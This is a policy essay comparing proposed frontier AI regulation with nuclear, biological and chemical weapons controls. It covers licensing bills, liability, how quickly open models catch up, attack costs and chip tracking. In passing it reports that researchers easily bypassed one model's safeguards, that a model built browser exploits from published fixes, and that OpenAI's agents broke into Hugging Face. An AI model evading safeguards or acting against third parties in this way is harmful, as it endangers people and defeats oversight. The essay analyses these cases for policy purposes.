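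*Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) describes a stricter rule that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed on 7 October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory within the Commerce Department, would write safety standards, and a developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met them. Her list of dangers includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's four categories leave out.

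*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes beyond Anthropic's June proposals. It outlines a law that includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the company, and government power to block risky training. The law would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

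*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, also from November, takes the comparison with weapons most literally. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. They would model it on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear sites and on biosafety levels. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do, with full access to facilities and models. They would deal only with national security, not business decisions or what a chatbot may say.

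*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December three bills before Congress went further. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who inspects | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reactor licence | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The commission's resident inspectors | The commission, before fuel goes in or at any later time |
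| White House Accord | Minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 | Auditors whom the company hires | The company, since the accord is voluntary |
| Anthropic's June proposals | The developer, in its own safety framework | An independent evaluator | A government agency in listed cases, perhaps only through a court |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Independent auditors and government experts | Release must wait for a successful audit |
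| Amodei's November plan | A law requiring risk assessments | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | The government, including during training |
| November hazard-scale framework | NIST with other federal agencies | Federal examiners inside the company | No blocking power specified |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing a licence |
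| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations | The government |

The proposals differ most in what happens when nobody is sure a model is safe. Under the MONITOR Act or Cantwell's framework, the developer cannot release the model until someone has approved it, as with a reactor. Under Anthropic's proposals, the developer may release it unless the agency finds that reports are missing, that the evaluator was unsuitable, that the evaluator had too little time or access, or that the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. Anthropic offers lawmakers an option that would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under that option, the agency would have no grounds to intervene if government scientists saw a danger that a careful evaluator had missed.

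In September senators were discussing an option in between. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), it would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The company would bear the burden of proof, as with a nuclear licence, but only when the Secretary asked for it.

Waiting for approval is the better default for a WMD-class model, because a mistaken release may be irreversible, while an unnecessary delay means losing some months of sales and benefits.

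The hazard-scale framework is weaker here than the regimes it copies. An examiner could report that a company had switched off its safeguards, but the framework doesn't specify who would then make the company stop. Nuclear inspectors get quick answers partly because everyone at the plant knows the commission can close it.

Most of the proposals also take effect late, whereas a reactor operator needs approval before loading fuel. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this, since evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. Hashim and colleagues add that the government could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of their development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

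### What RAND found in other industries

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American regimes that make private organisations meet security standards, including the rules for nuclear plants, hazardous chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records and defence contractors.

Companies' reports about themselves are unreliable. The health department at first relied mainly on self-assessments to check whether hospitals and insurers protected patients' data. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some had not even set up multi-factor login. It now sends outside assessors to many contractors.

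A regime also needs legal force. For years an industry group ran voluntary standards for the electricity grid, and some companies ignored them. The group asked Congress for the power to punish violations and got it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The White House Accord now has roughly as much legal force as the grid standards had before 2005, though it does call for outside auditors.

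Even compulsory regimes weaken without money and attention. Between 2010 and 2023 the health department lost 30% of the investigators who handle data breaches, and at one point had only 60, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. That programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so officials can no longer enforce it.

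Mitch and colleagues found that regulators seldom use their harshest penalties and mostly give companies time to correct faults. Losing a licence is an unusually strong threat in nuclear power, because a plant can't operate without one. A defence contractor, by contrast, can look for other customers if it finds the rules too strict.

The study couldn't establish which regime produces the best security, because organisations publish little about their failures. It also relied on 17 interviews, few of them with current employees of AI companies. It sketches four systems for AI, ranging from voluntary cooperation to binding federal standards with inspections, government break-in tests and the power to suspend operations. Mitch and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers, but say it should depend on how dangerous policymakers think AI will be. Someone who believes frontier models are like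 nuclear weapons would have to choose the strictest system, which is also the most expensive.

### From government monopoly to private licence

Congress began with a government monopoly, which was stricter than licensing. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the monopoly covered fissile material and nearly every plant that could produce it. The act also abolished patents on atomic weapons. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the bomb programme from the Army.

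After Congress opened reactors to private companies in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Critics argued that it neglected safety to help the industry grow, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. All three of the December bills risk repeating the mistake of combining promotion with regulation, because they would place the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, an earlier bill would have put approvals in the Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has long experience of secret research. An independent commission would be better protected from political and commercial pressure, though Congress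 would need longer to set one up.

AI companies' leaders still have far more discretion than the head of a nuclear utility. OpenAI's leadership, for instance, can reject its own safety group's advice, subject to oversight by the board. A utility's chief executive can't start a new reactor on their own authority, but a licensed operator on shift can shut one down without asking anyone. AI developers could similarly let any of several people halt a training run or withdraw a model, but require outside agreement before a WMD-class model is released or used internally.

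The best argument for leaving the decision to the company is that officials may abuse their power. The June export order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers over one narrow weakness, months after the company quarrelled with the Department of War. Anthropic proposes several protections against such abuse, including equal treatment of models with similar abilities and a fast appeal to the courts. Under its proposals, an agency could also impose a temporary ban in an emergency, but the ban would lapse unless a court upheld it. These protections answer the objection fairly well, and a chief executive with billions of dollars at stake isn't a neutral judge either.

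Some politicians would return to rules closer to those of 1946. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a cabinet department to police the industry. A ban would treat the most advanced models like nuclear bombs, which private companies may not own, rather than like reactors, which they may run under licence.

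### Who pays after a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, insurers would cover only a small part of what a serious reactor accident might cost, and companies were reluctant to build plants that could bankrupt them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to solve both problems. The government originally provided most of the cover, but the industry now funds it in two layers.

Each large plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, up to about $166 million for each reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the total in billions of dollars is

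0.5 + 95 × 0.166 ≈ 16.3

The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but not to pay any particular amount.

In return for the cap, victims of a major accident don't have to prove negligence. The insurance also covers suppliers and builders, so victims don't have to work out which company was responsible. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers gave money to evacuated families within days and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

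The shared layer also gives each operator a reason to care how its competitors behave. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an institute that sends experienced engineers to examine one another's plants.

The cap would fall far short of the cost of a disaster. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Victims or taxpayers would pay most of the cost of an American accident on that scale.

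### Liability when someone else commits the crime

Liability is meant to make a company count the harm it may do to others, but it can't do so fully when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a release would earn a developer $5 billion and had one chance in 1,000 of causing $10 trillion of damage, about the value of a million lives at the $10 million or so that American regulators often assign to each. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice what the developer would earn. But a developer worth $850 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $850 million and it still gains by going ahead. If a law like Price-Anderson capped its liability at $16.3 billion, the expected loss would fall to about $16 million. Liability therefore can't replace a licence where WMD-class harm is possible, and a cap would make the problem much worse.

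Compensation is also harder to arrange when someone uses a model to commit a crime. If a terrorist used a model's advice to spread a virus, the victims would have to show that the advice made a difference, even though the terrorist probably also read textbooks and may have consulted several models. Radiation can usually be traced to one plant, but a conversation with a model leaves evidence only if the developer kept the records. Anthropic keeps its records for 30 days, and someone running an open model at home may leave none.

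Courts often refuse to hold a company liable for a stranger's deliberate crime unless the company could have foreseen it. A developer that had rated its own model highly dangerous would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen its misuse. This gives developers another reason not to test their models for dangers unless the law requires it.

The nuclear system offers one solution, since it covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage, though not acts of war. An AI fund could likewise pay victims first, then divide the cost among developers according to whose model the attacker used and how well its developer had guarded it. The war exclusion would need more thought, because foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves. Far fewer companies would also be sharing the cost. Five developers would each have to promise almost $3.3 billion to match the nuclear fund.

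Liability works better when a model acts without anyone telling it to, because the harm doesn't depend on a criminal's use of the model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would fit the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, where the victim knew what had happened and whose agents had done it. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

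Developers that follow federal rules may ask for immunity in return, but nuclear law offers a precedent against granting it. In 1974, investigators found plutonium in the flat of Karen Silkwood, who worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma. A jury later awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages under state law. The company that ran the plant argued that only federal authorities could punish it over nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court disagreed in 1984. Anthropic likewise proposes that complying with federal rules should give developers no immunity from state lawsuits, even though this could cost Anthropic a great deal.

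*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* warns that protections written for makers of conventional weapons may shield companies that supply AI to the military when their models fail. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, a military contractor is usually not liable for a faulty design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. An AI company that hid a known danger might already lose this protection. The framework would also make companies liable for recklessly disregarding warning signs. This matters more for AI than for conventional weapons because developers discover many of their models' abilities only by looking for them.

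### Capture, cost and expertise

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was seeking rules that would hold back its rivals, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his support for regulation had long attracted this accusation. It needs checking clause by clause, because the option that would stop an agency from acting on its own judgement suits a large developer very well, but exposure to state lawsuits does not. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that a bill the company proposed would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage were at stake, a threshold that is high for most products but low for a weapon of mass destruction.

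Capture can also mean that regulators come to put the industry's interests first. In late 2001, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The operator objected, and the commission let the reactor run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern for the company's finances had influenced the delay.

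Bank examiners, another of the hazard-scale framework's models, have also missed a lot. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office, although dozens of federal examiners worked inside the bank. These failures are a reason to design the system better, since the alternative is for companies to inspect themselves. Rotating examiners and publishing their findings both help. Under the White House Accord, companies hire their own auditors. Anthropic suggests that the government rate private evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, so that a developer can't choose a lenient one.

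RAND found that many start-ups consider the security rules for defence work a serious barrier because they have no security staff. The usual response is to exempt small firms. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act reserved its heaviest duties for developers above two thresholds, $5 billion and $10 billion. These duties would have applied to roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

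This reply works only while dangerous models are expensive to train. If better techniques keep halving the necessary computing power every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in two years. That is well below Anthropic's threshold, which the company accepts may have to be replaced by a test based on capabilities. The select-agent rules don't exempt small laboratories, because their anthrax is as deadly as a large laboratory's. Small developers with WMD-class models should not be exempt either, although the government could help them pay for security.

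Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in different states. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork would be costly and confusing, and that federal law should override the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other organisations instead asked the Senate in September for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Nuclear law offers a decent compromise, in which only the federal government regulates radiation safety but state courts can award damages. This would suit AI once federal rules were at least as strict as the best state ones, which they are nowhere near yet.

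The most practical objection is that the government may not know enough to judge a frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised one proposed federal framework because its main requirements depend on test methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would decide that an internal model was safe enough to help build its successor. At present, the companies answer that question themselves, in private. Britain's AISI has shown that a government body can build tests that are hard for the best models, and fees like those reactor operators pay could fund similar work on a larger scale.

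A regulator would also have to work much faster than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can take years to review a new reactor, because developers release new models every few weeks. The regulator could license each developer once and let it assess and make small updates itself, as reactor operators do, but require separate approval for any model that might cross a capability threshold.

Building the institution takes time. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. That power is worth having first, because officials can judge that a company has lost control of a model long before they can certify that a model is safe.

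## What the controls achieve when other developers catch up

An order to halt binds only the company that receives it. Even if a developer guards its weights, vets its staff and customers, and submits to inspections, a rival may still build an equally dangerous model a few months later and publish it. In that case, the only benefit of the controls is the delay before the rival's release.

### Four ways an ability spreads

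A rival can acquire a guarded ability by developing it independently, reading about the method in published research, distilling the guarded model's answers, or stealing the weights or the know-how behind them. Rivals often combine these routes. OpenAI showed its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had to work the method out itself, matched o1 on many maths and programming tests with R1. It published R1's weights and described how it had trained the model, so later developers could look the method up.

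Security stops only theft, and access rules slow distillation. If *s*, *d*, *p* and *i* are the times a rival would need to succeed by stealing, distilling, reading published work and developing the ability independently, the rival has it after

*T* = min(*s*, *d*, *p*, *i*)

Suppose a rival could catch up in one month by stealing the developer's model, four by distilling it, six by using published research, or seven by working independently. Perfect security against theft would delay the rival by three months, preventing distillation would add two more, and if nobody published anything useful, the delay would grow by another month. Nothing the developer does to protect its own model can delay the rival beyond the seventh month.

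Terrorists can't train a frontier model themselves. They have to wait until somebody publishes a comparable one or fails to guard it, so the date that matters for them is the first release of open weights with the same ability.

Access rules may have worked for a while against Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on hacking. NIST found that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained mostly on answers about general knowledge and programming. If so, Anthropic's filters helped, because they sent hacking questions to a weaker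 model whose answers were less useful to copy.

### How far behind the open models are

The most careful public measurement of the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then looked for the older closed model that had performed about as well. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the long attack.

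The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. Epoch AI compares models on a general index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate index of hacking benchmarks. The newest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

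| Source and date | Open model | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General ability | Four months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability and hacking | Six months in general ability, four in hacking |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Six to seven months |
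| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About five months, counted to the release of the weights |

These figures depend a good deal on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones. Developers can train for a public test, so a small gap on a famous benchmark may understate the real one. General ability is also a poor guide to dangerous ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on one general index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), but it could not complete AISI's hardest range, presumably Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra had completed.

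The gaps in the table also start at a closed model's release. Its developer may have had the model for months by then, which would give it more time to prepare than the table suggests, provided it starts when its tests first show the danger. The table covers only hacking and general ability. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its results, and nobody has published a comparable series for biology.

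Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a head start. Anthropic restricted access to it in April 2026, and on 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. This resembled Project Glasswing on a smaller scale, with a far shorter head start.

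Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote in September that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived. The researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Barry's longer gap suggests that GLM-5.3 may still have been slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. Even so, the first plausibly comparable model arrived less than three months after Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have such models within six to 12 months.

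Moonshot was more cautious with its next model. The company said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

### What an attack costs a year later

Once several developers have an ability, its price falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

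If a task costs *C*₀ today and the trend continues, its cost after *t* years is

*C* = *C*₀ / 13^*t*

GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on AISI's range cost $168. A task at that price would then cost about $13 in a year and about $1 in two. Someone with $10,000 could pay for about 60 such attacks today and about 10,000 in two years.

But Epoch AI measured this rate on benchmarks, and it may not hold for dangerous tasks. Even on benchmarks, the rate slows from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that costs fall five- to tenfold a year, with about threefold from better algorithms. At fivefold a year, the $168 attack would cost $1 after a little over three years.

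AISI's prices are the closest evidence for hacking. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. At that pace, the price would fall 15-fold in a year. A similar comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro shows a 45-fold fall in about five months. Two comparisons of list prices can't establish a rate, but they give no reason to think that hacking is an exception to falling costs. Biology may well be one, because cheaper answers from a model don't make laboratory equipment cheaper or a novice better at laboratory work.

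The main barrier today is the model's safeguards, not the price. Most people could afford $168, but a closed model with working safeguards will refuse to attack a stranger's network however much they pay. Once comparable open weights are available, attackers can remove the safeguards, and the number of attacks they can afford will then depend on the falling price.

### What the bought time is good for

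Four to seven months is enough time to repair a lot of software, but users aren't protected until they install the repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment that simulated an unsophisticated attacker using GLM-5.3. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its security fixes before the finished update reaches users. The model worked out the flaws from those fixes and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

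The experiment was harder than it would seem from the $1,000, because the team spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox, including preparation. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. But Ament and colleagues make a good case that developers should keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them, because for a few days after a fix is published, the flaw can be more dangerous than if nobody had noticed it.

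Medical defences take longer to develop. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. That was extraordinarily fast, but eleven months is still longer than any gap in the table. A head start in biology therefore helps mainly if health agencies have already begun preparing, for instance by testing vaccine designs for whole families of viruses or by stockpiling masks. They shouldn't wait for proof that an open model is dangerous, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

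Legislators are slower still. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Within a few months, a government can use its existing powers or pass a short emergency measure, but it can't design a regulator.

A developer that restricts a model should have to show that the time before others catch up was used. It could state at the start what has to be finished and by when, then report how many flaws its partners have found, confirmed and repaired, and what share of machines are running the repairs. Anthropic's count of more than 10,000 flaws covers only how many were found.

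Testers could measure the value of early access more directly when the first comparable open model appears. With the makers' permission, they could use the model to attack software whose makers had early access and similar software whose makers did not. If it broke into both equally often, the head start would have achieved little. For biology, the developer could report how many vaccine candidates had entered human trials, or how many laboratories that sell DNA had begun to check orders for dangerous sequences.

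### Anthropic's dropped promise

Strict controls slow a developer down, and a less careful rival may take the lead. In its first safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less than the company had hoped. A single company also couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do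 alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular risk reports. The company said it would consider a delay if it led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Other developers could realistically catch up. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on its general index in November 2026.

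On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatures show that distrust of the company is widespread, but they don't show whether pausing alone would have reduced the danger.

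The effect of one company pausing alone depends on where its rivals' progress comes from. Suppose a company with a two-month lead stops for six months. A rival that develops everything itself will be four months ahead when the company resumes. But a rival that depends on distilling the leader's models will catch up after two months and then slow down, because it has nothing left to copy. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot depends partly on distillation. OpenAI and Google do not, so Anthropic's argument is much stronger as a reason to keep up with them than as a reason to stay ahead of Chinese developers.

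The argument also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whichever company would otherwise lead. Every company in a race can believe this about itself, but some of them must be wrong.

### Conditional promises

A developer that fears falling behind can promise to pause if its main rivals also pause and an outside body checks all of them. If the rivals refuse, the developer gives up almost nothing, and they can no longer use the excuse that nobody else would stop.

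OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to say so publicly and to remain more protective than the rival. This is understandable for one company, but if every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful developers would gradually lower the standard for all.

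The condition has to be realistic. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 still isn't in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and several never have. An agreement that required only the few frontier developers to join would have a better chance than one that required every developer. The companies would probably need government approval, since competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. A law that imposed the same wait on all of them, as Amodei proposes, would avoid the competition law problem in the United States but wouldn't solve the problem of foreign competitors.

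In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that voluntary pauses can work between countries. Armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks co-founded, has criticized Anthropic. That criticism is in slight tension with his argument but compatible with it, since someone can think a lone pause is futile and still object when a company presents itself as safe while racing.

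### Counting chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to control the chips that train and run AI models. Chips are much easier to control than weights because they are physical objects, very few companies can make the best ones, and a stolen chip is noticeably missing. Sellers would need a licence naming each chip's recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check the chips on site against the records, with help from tamper-evident cameras, and confirm that obsolete chips had been destroyed. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and switch itself off in a forbidden country.

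These controls could help a careful developer by limiting how fast a careless rival can catch up. The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's large AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the estimated computing capacity of the largest American one. Yet Chinese open models trail by months rather than years. Better techniques, distillation and smuggling may all have narrowed the gap. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

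The uranium comparison also weakens with time, because a chip can run better models as techniques improve, while a kilogram of enriched uranium doesn't become more powerful. Tracking chips therefore constrains the training of new frontier models much better than it constrains the use of already published open models.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence to manage rivalry between great powers. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to a dominating AI would sabotage the project, first by spying and covert tampering, then by open cyberattacks, and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the superpowers, and they advise building large data centres far from cities.

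This conflicts with strong security. Weights guarded at SL5 are harder to steal, but a foreign state would also find the project harder to watch or sabotage quietly, so it might act earlier or more violently. Deterrence also needs a line that both sides can recognise. The step from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them may be much harder to recognise than a missile launch, because it may happen gradually inside a company. Agreed inspections, which Hendrycks and colleagues also support, would be far better than leaving each side to guess.

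### Resilience and its limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put much less effort into keeping abilities scarce. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that non-proliferation is very hard to enforce once many people know how to build a technology and its cost keeps falling. They also argue that non-proliferation concentrates the technology in a few companies, so one failure can affect everyone and fewer people can work on defences. They would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to prevent, absorb and recover from attacks whatever model the attacker uses.

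Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in part, that some misuse is better stopped outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster. The recipient's email filter can check the sender and the link, and it works just as well against an email written by hand. They also point out that earlier tools for finding software flaws automatically did not give attackers a lasting advantage, because defenders could use them to check software before releasing it.

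The measurements above support them on feasibility, since an ability that reaches open models within months does not stay scarce. Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai made the same point about defenders when it launched GLM-5.3.

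The reply is that some attacks are far cheaper than the defences against them. The anthrax letters of 2001 required only a small quantity of spores and postage, while a 2012 study by Schmitt and Zacchia put the cost of decontamination alone at about $320 million. Hendrycks and colleagues add that power and water companies often run software for years without repairs because they can't interrupt the service. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk management, thought this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

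Hendrycks and colleagues would spread a technology widely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. The rule is sensible, but the same model can favour defenders of some systems and attackers of others. A browser maker can ship a repair within days, while a water company may need years to replace one control system. The rule therefore supports a longer restriction on abilities to attack systems that nobody can repair quickly.

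Some protection against new diseases is possible, though expensive. At an assumed $20 each, reusable respirators for all of the roughly 340 million Americans would cost about $7 billion, less than IFP's estimate for full-scale SL5 data centres, and would work against many airborne germs that nobody has identified yet. They would not stop every infection, and people would have to wear them in time. A developer with a model that could help start an epidemic therefore has good reason to pay for some of this protection while it still controls the model, and to keep the weights closed even afterwards.

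## Where AI resembles nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and where it does not

Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have little in common except how many people they can kill, and the controls on each depend on how the dangerous material behaves. A developer could sensibly register every chip, which treats its hardware like uranium, or pay for respirators, which treats its model like a pathogen. It therefore needs to know which of these weapons a model resembles, and in what respect.

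### Feature by feature

The table compares model weights with fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb), pathogens, chemical precursors (the ingredients of a chemical weapon) and software exploits (programs that use a flaw in other software to break in). It includes exploits, which aren't usually weapons of mass destruction, because they are files, like model weights.

| Feature | AI weights | Fissile material | Pathogens | Chemical precursors | Software exploits |
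|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Exact and almost free | Impossible; more must come from a reactor or enrichment plant | A sample grows in culture | Impossible; more must come from a factory | Exact and free |
| Detection | Stored copies are easy to hide; large data centres are not | Radiation helps, though shielding weakens it; plants are large | A vial is very easy to hide | Bulk orders leave trade records | Very hard until someone uses one |
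| Peaceful uses | Most kinds of office work and research | Electricity, research, medicine | Vaccines, treatments, diagnosis | Dyes, pesticides, plastics, medicines | Testing and repairing software |
| Holders | A few companies at first, anyone once the weights are open | Nine states with bombs; just over 20 countries with usable material | Many laboratories, and nature | Thousands of companies | The finder at first, anyone after publication |
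| From possession to harm | Run the model; a biological attack also needs laboratory work | Build a bomb and deliver it | Grow, prepare and release it | Make the weapon in quantity and spread it | Run it against an unrepaired computer |
| Acting by itself | Can plan and carry out long tasks | No | Spreads and evolves, but cannot plan | No | A worm spreads by fixed instructions |

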